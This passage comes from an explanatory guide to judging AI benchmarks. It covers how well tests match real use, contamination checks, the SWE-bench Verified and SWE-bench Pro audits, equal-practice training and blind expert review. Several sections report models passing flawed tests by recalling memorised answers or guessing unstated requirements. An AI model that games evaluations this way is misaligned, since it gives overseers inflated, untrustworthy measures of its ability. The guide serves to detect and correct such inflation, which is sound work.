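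The result depends on how she draws the categories. If she had grouped advice and spreadsheet formulas under "analysis", the 100 spreadsheet items would have seemed to cover the advice as well, and the uncovered share would have dropped to 65%. She should therefore choose the categories before she looks at the test items, and decide how many items a category needs to count as covered.

### What people ask models to do

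A company that hasn't yet used a model has no requests of its own to sample, and a regulator usually cares about the public as a whole. Both have to rely on published data, and the main sources differ considerably.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a study of 1.5 million ordinary ChatGPT conversations, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025) gives the shares by topic. Practical guidance, the category closest to advice, made up 29% of use, and writing and looking for information made up 24% each. Technical help, which combines programming, mathematics and data analysis, had fallen from 12% to 5%. Programming alone was 4.2% of messages. Some mathematics is probably counted as tutoring, a part of practical guidance that made up 10.2% of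 messages, because a pupil may want an explanation as well as an answer.

These shares change quickly, and writing had fallen from 36% to 24% in a year. A chart in *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article about the same study, puts writing at 28.1%, probably because it averages over the whole period. The shares also differ between work and private use, and writing made up 40% of work-related messages.

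The study leaves out business accounts because its data come only from the Free, Plus and Pro plans, as eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) notes. The data also end in mid-2025, before much of the growth in agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that active users of OpenAI's agent Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Inside OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for business use.

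In February 2026, tasks from computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, according to the company's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). That is seven times the share of technical help on ChatGPT. But Anthropic matches conversations to occupational tasks, while OpenAI sorts them by topic, so an evaluator can't directly compare the two companies' figures for writing or advice.

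The 35% also leaves out some of the coding that people do with Claude. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* reports that since August 2025 the share of computer and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% in chat but risen by 14% in the API, the interface that developers use to connect Claude to their own software. The API figures, however, can exaggerate how many coding jobs people set, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many small calls and the index labels them as distinct tasks.

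Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) samples conversations every day, whereas earlier editions each drew on a single week. Personal use makes up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and nearly 50% at weekends, or about 39% over a whole week, according to *Anthropic最新报告摸透全球打工人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Tax questions surged just before the American filing deadline in April. An evaluator who samples a single week of logs may therefore pick an unusual one.

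Companies publish their usage data as totals by category, so an evaluator who relies on it has to accept their categories. With public chat logs, she can read the messages and sort them herself. One such collection, WildChat, came from people who agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to a chatbot. They are unlikely to paste in a client's contract or a medical record, so the logs probably contain less confidential work than everyday use does. OpenAI used WildChat to check the programs that sorted its own usage data.

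O\*NET, a US government database, lists the tasks that make up each occupation, whether or not anyone uses AI for them. It is useful for claims about "work" in general, but it doesn't cover private requests. It is also incomplete. According to Nordqvist's *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (2026), a Stanford project called TaskNet interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O\*NET. The interviews also missed some tasks, matching 75% of those in O\*NET, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026).

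### Where the figure of a tenth comes from

In *A benchmark map of the US economy* (October 2026), Mercor, a company that sells evaluations and training data, compared 29 benchmarks with all 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks in O\*NET. An AI model read each benchmark prompt and tagged it with every O\*NET task it seemed to match. Mercor counted a task as covered if it matched at least five prompts.

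By that rule, the benchmarks cover 924 tasks across 208 occupations. An occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is. O\*NET lists 22 tasks for lawyers, for example, from drafting contracts to supervising assistants, and five prompts about contracts would be enough for the occupation to count.

Mercor then estimated that the covered tasks take up about 10% of American working hours, and that the rest goes to tasks with little or no coverage. It used figures from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who had a language model estimate the share of working time spent on each task.

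Benchmark coverage varies widely with the unit used to measure it. The benchmarks reach 16 of the 22 job families (73%), 23% of occupations, 5% of tasks and about 10% of hours, so a coverage figure is unclear unless its unit is given.

The 10% figure is probably too low for benchmarks as a whole. Mercor left out benchmarks that leading models have nearly mastered, mostly required at least 25 public tasks, and limited the number of benchmarks per job family because software engineering would otherwise have dominated. Adding benchmarks could only raise the coverage, as Mercor acknowledges, and it calls the results provisional. The total amount of work also includes manual work that no language model could do, so the 10% understates coverage of the work someone might use a model for.

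With only five prompts, the score of a model that passes about half of them has a standard error of 22 points, which is too large to detect most improvements. The tags also add some error, since Mercor compared its model judge with human experts only on its own APEX benchmarks.

Mercor benefits if people believe that existing tests leave out most work. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), its chief executive says the company sells evaluation and training data to AI developers and large companies, and had just raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. That financial interest is a reason to check Mercor's method, and the company has published enough of it for others to do so.

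An earlier academic study, whose tagging method Mercor followed, supports the general picture. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) mapped 43 agent benchmarks to O\*NET and found them overwhelmingly concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital and so within an agent's reach, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve management. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. They attribute the imbalance to benchmark makers favouring fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify.

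Their headline coverage figure, 56.5%, is much higher than Mercor's. It appears to be the share of job families with at least one match, since 56.5% is 13 out of 23. Their results also show that adding more tasks to a benchmark does little to widen its coverage. WebShop, a test of online shopping, has 12,251 tasks and covers two job families. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, has 220 tasks and covers 11, the most of any in the study. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues deliberately spread their tasks over 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output.

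### How benchmark makers choose their items

Many benchmarks are not planned that way. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% drew at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks. Another 12.3% used only datasets that were easy to obtain. More than half (55.2%) used targeted sampling, in which the makers deliberately pick items from a defined range of tasks. This can produce good coverage, but it depends on the makers' judgement of what matters.

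Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 42.6% took items from earlier benchmarks, so tasks missing from an old benchmark can also be missing from newer ones. Exact matching was the only scoring method in 40.7% of the benchmarks, which further limits what they can cover, because it can't properly score responses to a request such as "make this letter kinder". The review covers academic conference papers up to 2024, so it offers little evidence about the agent benchmarks on Mercor's map, but it shows that coverage was already a weakness before agents arrived.

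Occupational categories can hide omissions within a subject. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, developed a method, first posted in 2025, that looks for finer gaps. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. Another model gives every feature a label. The researchers run a benchmark's items through the model and measure how strongly each concept responds. For a concept c,

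coverage of c = (total response of c over all items) / (average total response of all concepts)

A value of 1 means the benchmark covers the concept as much as it does the average concept, and a value near zero means the concept is missing from it.

In an analysis using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, were missing from all ten benchmarks, including some legal concepts. The concepts with the lowest coverage included how an assistant should keep professional boundaries when a user asks it to role-play. Discussions of English Premier League football had some of the highest coverage.

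The method can find omissions that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't show how much they matter. Depending on the benchmark, a model judge rated only 4.9% to 34.5% of the Llama concepts as relevant to it. A concept may also be activated by an item that doesn't test it, as when an arithmetic problem about goals scored activates the football features without requiring any knowledge of football. And the autoencoder can only reveal gaps in concepts that it has learned to represent. An evaluator could partly address these problems by running her own requests through the same network and looking for concepts that are common in them but rare in the benchmark.

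### Reweighting a gain

Once the evaluator knows how use divides, she can turn separate gains into one overall gain. Suppose checkable tasks make up 20% of use and a new model improves on them by 25 points, while it improves by 3 points on everything else. The gain over all use is

0.20 × 25 + 0.80 × 3 = 5 + 2.4 = 7.4 points

If w is the share of use that is checkable, the gain is 3 + 22w points. It ranges from 3 points when no use is checkable to 25 when all of it is, rising 2.2 points for every 10 percentage points of checkable use.

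To weight by economic value, she also needs to know how much a checkable request is worth compared with other requests. If it is worth v times as much, checkable requests make up wv / (wv + 1 − w) of the total value. With w at 20% and v at 4, that share is 0.8 / 1.6, or 50%, and the gain rises to 14 points.

| How the evaluator sets the weights | Checkable share | Overall gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
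| Share of technical help on ChatGPT, mid-2025 | 5% | 4.1 |
| The example, by number of requests | 20% | 7.4 |
| Share of computer and mathematical tasks on Claude.ai, February 2026 | 35% | 10.7 |
| The example, if a checkable request is worth half as much as another | 11% | 5.4 |
| The example, if a checkable request is worth four times as much | 50% | 14.0 |

The rows for ChatGPT and Claude.ai count all technical work as checkable and everything else as uncheckable, which is only roughly true. A program can't check whether code will be easy to maintain, but it can check the answers to some requests for information, such as the date of a battle.

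The 3-point gain on the other tasks is usually the least certain number in the calculation, because developers publish the gain on checkable tasks but someone has to measure the gain on the rest. An evaluator who doesn't know it can call it x and write the overall gain as 5 + 0.8x. The overall gain is then 5 points if the other tasks stay the same, and zero if they get worse by 6.25 points. Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on checkable instructions lowered the quality of a model's general answers, so a loss of this kind is possible.

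### Counting requests or counting dollars

Counting requests gives a question about dinner the same weight as a week of engineering. This matters more as people give agents longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues estimate a nearly tenfold rise during the first half of 2026 in the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours.

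The most frequent requests also aren't always the most important. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's study of 207,049 sessions of research use, data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions, but the scientists it surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. Use depends partly on what models already do well. People may rarely ask for help with a valuable task because the previous model did it badly, and a count of requests would then give almost no weight to the improvement they most want.

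SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, weights the coverage of its benchmark GDPx by value. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) argues that it is a mistake to choose subjects by their share of GDP or from O\*NET, because AI's effects are very uneven and will become more so. It adds that many tasks already don't justify the price of a leading model, so anyone who wants to track the best models should test them where they will make the most difference. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including biology, cybersecurity and law.

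This is a good argument for a company deciding whether to pay for an expensive model. But it relies on a forecast of where AI will be valuable, which depends on what models will be able to do, and that is what the benchmark is supposed to measure. If AI turns out to be most useful in hospital administration, GDPx will miss it. Developers also have the most reason to buy training data for the fields likely to bring in the most revenue, so a value-weighted test may lean towards the same work as training does.

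"Value" can also be measured in several ways, one of which is pay. American employers pay computer and mathematical staff $563.6 billion a year, office and administrative staff $869.8 billion and managers $1,326.3 billion, according to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*. Weighting fields by total pay would put management well ahead of computing, yet GDPx doesn't include management. Pay also gives no weight to what people do outside their jobs, which made up about 70% of ChatGPT use in OpenAI's study. A question about whether two medicines are safe together may matter more to the person asking it than anything she does at work that day.

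The right weights depend on the decision. A department that wants to know how often its staff will get a usable answer should weight by number of requests, and a finance director who wants to know what the model will save should weight by money saved. An evaluator who isn't sure can calculate both. In the example, the results are 7.4 and 14 points. If the new model is worth buying at 7.4, she doesn't need to decide how much each request is worth.

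## Testing whether a score survives new questions

A benchmark can cover the right kinds of work and still give a model too high a score, because the model may have seen the questions during training. Evaluators have several ways to check for this. The easier checks show whether a model has seen a question, but measuring how much that raised its score requires questions the model hasn't seen, and good ones take a lot of work to write.

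### Searching the training data

A developer can search its training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical stretches of text, near-duplicates and tasks with a similar meaning.

A search for exact text misses reworded questions, so it's necessary to search for similar meaning too. Test content can also enter training data through datasets derived from a benchmark, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. A search through 1,535 added tasks can't find test content in the far larger body of text that a model learned from earlier. Outsiders can rarely search at all, since few developers publish their training data.

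### Asking the model to finish the question

Anyone who can run a model can give it the opening of a test question and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, which attributes Qwen models' gains from training on random rewards to contamination, reports results from this check. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and, from the partial text alone, gave the right answer to 53.6% of the problems. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems published after Qwen2.5, neither model completed the text of any problem.

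An evaluator who tests for memorization by asking a model to complete a question has to hide enough of the text that the model can't easily guess the rest. When Qwen was shown 80% of each problem from AIME 2025, a contest held after its training, it still completed the wording of 5 of the 30. Contest problems often end in stock phrases that a model can guess, so the evaluator also needs a newer set of similar problems as a baseline.

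The same researchers then trained Qwen on computer-generated arithmetic that it could not have seen before. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy, but random rewards did not. This is good evidence for their explanation, although a habit that suits contest problems might not help with long arithmetic expressions.

Newer models show similar signs. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a check that hides a part of an item that can't be inferred from the remaining text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed the hidden part correctly much less often on newly generated items than on existing benchmarks.

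A model that can't recite a question may still have trained on it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested detection methods on a model that researchers had deliberately trained on test items and then trained further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, a method that looks for verbatim recall averaged about 55%. A method that compares the model with a reference model reached about 88%, but an outside evaluator seldom has a suitable clean model to use as the reference.

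### Questions from before and after the cutoff

A model can't have memorised a question that nobody had written when its training ended. If it does much better on older questions than on newer ones, a likely reason is that the older ones were in its training data.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) applies this check to forecasting questions. Every model with enough older questions scored 5 to 26 points higher on them than on newer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 got 65.2% of 155 older questions right and 50.0% of 50 newer ones. Forecasting is an extreme case, because a model trained after an event may already know how it turned out. With only 50 newer questions, the 95% interval for Claude's 15-point difference is also wide, from about −1 to 31 points.

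*ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, shows the opposite pattern. Fourteen of its 15 models did at least as well on the newer questions, although only three questions counted as newer for GPT-5.4. Newer questions may also happen to be easier, which would hide any benefit from remembering older ones. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) deals with this by comparing tasks of similar difficulty. On easy tasks, an agent using GPT-5 scored 61.8 on older ones and 61.6 on newer ones. On hard tasks, it scored 18.2 on older ones and 22.5 on newer ones. The agent did not do consistently better on older tasks, but with 40 tasks split into six groups, the comparison could easily miss a small advantage.

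A model's training cutoff date is often uncertain. A stated cutoff usually applies only to the first stage of training, according to *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026). Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Pro but released the model in February 2026, so later training could have included problems from the July 2025 physics olympiad. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. Using only questions published after a model's release is safer, but it leaves even fewer questions for testing a new model.

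### Changing the wording or the numbers

An evaluator who can't wait for new questions can alter the old ones. *VeRA* (2026) turned public mathematics problems into small programs that produce the same problem with new numbers and work out the new answer, then tested 16 models on the originals and the variants.

New numbers can make a problem harder as well as less familiar, a particular worry with AIME because its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. The researchers therefore put a second set, Beyond-AIME, through the same process. It is also difficult but far less widely used, and scores on it hardly changed. AIME scores fell by 13.2 points more than Beyond-AIME scores (95% interval 9.9 to 16.4), and the extra drop appeared in all 16 models. This is strong evidence that familiarity still inflated scores on well-known mathematics tests in 2026.

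Programming benchmarks show similar signs. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) compares 89 tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE with versions that have slightly different requirements or starting code. It concludes that leading models may be overfitting to particular benchmarks, and also reports finding test sets in the training data of base models. Changing a requirement can also make a task harder, so the drop in scores measures exposure only if both versions are equally hard for a programmer who has seen neither.

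Altered questions keep the structure of the originals, so a model that has memorised the method for a problem can apply it to new numbers. This check will not detect that advantage.

### GSM1k and the problem of equal difficulty

Writing entirely new questions avoids that weakness, but the new questions have to be as hard as the old ones. If they are harder, every model's score falls, even if the model has never seen the original test. This happened with ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. Koyejo recalls in *Compass and certificate* that accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on a new test set that researchers built in 2019, and describes the new set as harder than the original.

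The best-known attempt to match the difficulty of a language model benchmark with new questions is GSM1k, a counterpart to GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, introduced it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Human writers saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number, without help from a language model. Other workers solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers then cut the set to 1,205 so that its answers would be about as large as GSM8K's.

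Three tests compared the new problems with GSM8K. Workers who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 of the new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two models whose training data predates GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, but such models are so poor at arithmetic that this is weak evidence of a match.

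Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it, but the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Overfitted models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower but solved more than half of the new problems.

Contamination explains only part of the drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text, a sign of having been trained on it, tended to lose more points, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models showed little sign of having been trained on the text. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their published training data but hardly overfitted, so finding a test question in the training data isn't enough to show that a score is inflated. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected training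 data resembling the benchmark, or picked the version of a model that scored best on it.

*Excess Separability* (2026) objects that a gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores is as consistent with imperfectly matched problems as with memorisation. The number of steps is indeed a rough measure of difficulty. But people solved slightly more of the GSM1k problems, and some Claude models scored higher on them, so a general difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the large drops in other models.

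GSM8K is now too easy to separate leading models, and the finding that leading models did not overfit applies only to those of 2024. Researchers still use GSM1k on smaller models, and *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports drops of 2 to 7% for the SDAR-Chat family. The AIME result from *VeRA* is more relevant to newer models and less reassuring.

### How many new questions are enough

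Suppose a model gets 82% of 500 public questions right and 76% of 200 new ones. The exposure gap appears to be 6 points. If each set is a random sample of questions of its kind, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 500 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 200) = √(0.000295 + 0.000912) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 6.8 points, on either side of the estimate, from about −1 to 13. Since that includes zero, the test can't show that the gap is real. It can't rule out a gap of 12 points either, so the developer has no grounds for claiming that the model passed.

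About three quarters of the variance comes from the 200 new questions. If the true gap is 6 points, the evaluator needs roughly 1,100 new questions for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero. The 500 public questions also limit the precision, so the margin of error would be 3.4 points even with unlimited new questions.

The change in the gap from one model to the next is even more uncertain than the gap itself. If the previous model scored 62% on the public questions and 60% on the new ones, the gap grew by 4 points, from 2 to 6, but the interval for that increase runs from about −7 to 15 points if the four scores are independent.

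The GSM1k comparison had more than 1,200 problems in each set, so the margin of error is about 3 points for a model that gets 80% right. A drop of 8 points is well outside that margin, but a drop of 2 points in a single model could be chance.

Testing more models doesn't make up for having few questions. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 private ones. Its 28 models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public questions, with an interval from 1.5 to 6.3. That interval accounts for the choice of models but not for the choice of the 30 public questions, which may just have been hard. The author therefore says the comparison is not a test of contamination.

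The same benchmark's rule for unclear results is to add questions whenever the interval crosses the pass mark. The rule prevents a premature verdict, but an evaluator who keeps adding questions until the interval clears the mark will get too many false alarms. It is better to fix both the number of questions and the pass mark in advance. *AusClinBench* discloses that its pass mark was raised from 90% to 95% after some results were known.

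### Keeping the questions private

Questions stop being new once developers can train on them. A private test set is the check that takes the most work, because someone has to write the questions, keep them secret and eventually replace them.

Testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer's computers. Zhang and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on them, but kept a few extra problems unused in case they did. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 so that others could inspect it. Repeated testing also makes a private set less reliable, because a developer who submits many versions of a model and keeps the best is adapting to the questions without ever seeing them.

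Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from checking it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that the company disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contains or how it was vetted. A private test would be easier to trust if an independent organisation wrote and ran it.

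### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was the usual measure of progress in AI programming. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, used real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. A model receives a report and the project's code from before the repair, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. It passes if the project's tests for the repair succeed and everything that worked before still works.

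Some of those tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each. It published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI had wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures.

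OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the problem report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the report didn't describe. For example, one report described a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests covered three. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

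The audit covered tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. To score much higher, a model would have to pass tests with requirements that it had no fair way to determine.

A model can pass benchmark tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, involving the web framework Django, required a setting called `edit_only` that wasn't in the task description. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from around Django 4.1.

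OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns to draw out details the models could only have remembered. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the specifics of published repairs. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task's description and repair when given only its identification number. Because GPT-5 could see the answers and might have hinted at them, a judge model checked the strongest cases for leaks. Independent research cited in *Beyond Passing Tests* also suggests that models remember tasks. Given only a problem report, models can name the faulty file in up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks but at most 53% of tasks from other projects.

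This is convincing evidence of exposure, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points the exposure added. The faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so a model's true score could be higher or lower than the published one. The effect on gains is clearer, because near the top of the scale a model that has memorized more of the repairs can outscore one that is better at programming.

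A model can also find the answer during the test, because each project's later history includes the published repair. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a version of the test that deletes this history and blocks internet access.

### What happened to its replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, built by Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which announced that CAIS's own dashboard would use the benchmark. OpenAI's February tests found that models had memorised much less of it, and none could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

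OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months after making it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers, with five assigned to each task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* lists the main faults as overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions and tests so lenient that incomplete work could pass.

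The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 of the 731 tasks, so even by the lower count it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The agents attributed only about 30 broken tasks to lenient tests, so the model passed at least about 26 tasks whose faults should have made them harder. It may have memorized the repairs or guessed the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, but the audit doesn't show which.

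Developers have acknowledged the risk of memorisation. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI put a warning about it beside GPT-5.5's score on SWE-bench Pro in April 2026, and that Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 mentions problems flagged by its memorisation checks. He wants developers to publish the results of such checks with every score, along with a second score on the cleaner tasks. OpenAI hasn't published its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't calculate that second score from its audit.

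### Giving every model the same practice

A model that has practised one kind of question will also do well on new questions of that kind, so new questions can't reveal an advantage that comes from practice. The model's lead may shrink only when the kind of question changes, as it did with the unfamiliar instructions in IFBench.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposes giving every model the same practice before the test. The researchers divided 56 base models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later. With equal computing power used in training, the newer models led by 7 points on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and by 19 points on GSM8K. After the researchers trained all the models further on the same practice material (about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000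 problems for GSM8K), the newer models no longer led.

The researchers also gave practice only to older models, which then led unpractised ones by a similar margin. Further practice for both groups removed the difference. Memorised answers were probably not the main cause of the newer models' lead, because on two other benchmarks these models had no advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

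Benchmarks agree more about which models are best when every model gets the same practice before being tested. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, with and without this practice. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Practice raised the average from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, the chance that two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order rose from 76% to 88% on average.

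The method needs suitable practice material, and Wang and Heckel (2026) found in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the choice of material could change a model's MATH-500 score by more than 16 points. They avoid the problem by letting each model practise on the test questions, with the correct answer to only one of them. For the other questions, training rewards the answer that the model gives most often. In the published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra reasoning training beat the base model by an average of 27 points, but that lead almost disappeared after equal practice. One exception, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead. This fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that distillation extends what a model can solve while RLVR mostly makes it more reliable.

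An evaluator can give models equal practice only if she can train them, and the 61 models in the ranking study had at most 14 billion parameters. Testing after equal practice shows how good a model could become at a task, which helps a company that plans to train the model on its own data. But most buyers want to know how good the model already is, and a company that uses it as it comes benefits from whatever practice the developer has given it.

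If everyone adopted the method, developers would have less reason to train for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarks as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no stable outcome, so some developer can always gain by changing its strategy. When all models get equal practice, the game has exactly one stable outcome under mild conditions, and that outcome ranks the models by their underlying quality.

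### Whether to trust the ranking more than the score

Moritz Hardt, who worked on both studies of equal practice, thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be repaired, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), he argues that people should rely on benchmarks for rankings, not scores. His main evidence comes from image recognition, where accuracy changed from one dataset to the next but the order of the models stayed much the same, even on a dataset that researchers had designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible.

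Hardt doesn't extend this confidence to language models as people test them now, because a worse model can rank first if it has practiced more for the test. Exposure to the answers can also change a ranking considerably. When the researchers kept only the 94 forecasting questions whose answers no model could have known, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.53 with the old one. With so few questions, some of that movement is surely due to chance.

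Koyejo compares a benchmark to a compass because it can point developers in the right direction but can't certify that a system is ready to use. A buyer choosing between two models at the same price needs only a ranking. If one costs twice as much, she also needs to know how much better it is, which a ranking doesn't show.

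## Testing whether passing the automatic check means the work is good

Testing a model on new questions can't show whether the automatic checker is any good, because the same checker marks the answers. A model could score as well on new questions as on the public ones and still produce work that nobody would use. Someone who knows the subject has to look at the work to measure the checker gap, which is the difference between passing the check and doing good work.

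### How to run a blind review

The evaluator draws two random samples of work that the checker has marked, one from the passes and one from the failures. Experts read both samples because the checker can pass unacceptable work or fail acceptable work. Tests borrowed from real software projects, for example, can fail acceptable work because, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains, programmers write them to confirm one specific change, not to define what every correct solution must do.

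She then adds work that people did on the same kind of task, removes anything that identifies the author, and shuffles the pile so that the reviewers don't know who or what produced each piece. They also shouldn't know how the checker marked it. They decide whether they would accept each piece as it stands. If they wouldn't, they write down the main reason and estimate how many minutes the repair would take. A second reviewer should read some of the pieces independently to show the evaluator how often experts disagree. The human work gives her a baseline. If the reviewers reject 30% of what competent people produce, she can't attribute every rejection of the model's work to the model's shortcomings.

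Records of what a company or project accepted are a poor substitute for this review. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, and a project's maintainers merge it if they want it in the official code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) analysed 8,106 such requests and linked rejections to workflow and timing as well as to failing tests and incomplete fixes. Maintainers also merge changes that don't achieve their purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Reviewers therefore need enough time to run the work as well as read it.

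The results combine into a single figure. Let a be the share of all work that passes the checker, w the share of passed work that the reviewers reject, and f the share of failed work that they accept. Then

checker gap = a × w − (1 − a) × f

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the work passes the automatic check, and that reviewers reject 40% of the work that passes and accept 5% of the work that fails. The pass rate is then higher than the reviewers' acceptance rate by 0.60 × 0.40 − 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.22, or 22 percentage points. An evaluator who reviewed only the work that passed would estimate the gap at 24 points.

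If the reviewers read 100 passes and 50 failures, the margin of error on those 22 points is about 6 points either way. If two models are each reviewed this way, the margin of error on the difference between their checker gaps is about 9 points. A review of this size can therefore detect a large checker gap, but it would easily miss a 3-point increase in the gap from one model to the next.

### None of fifteen

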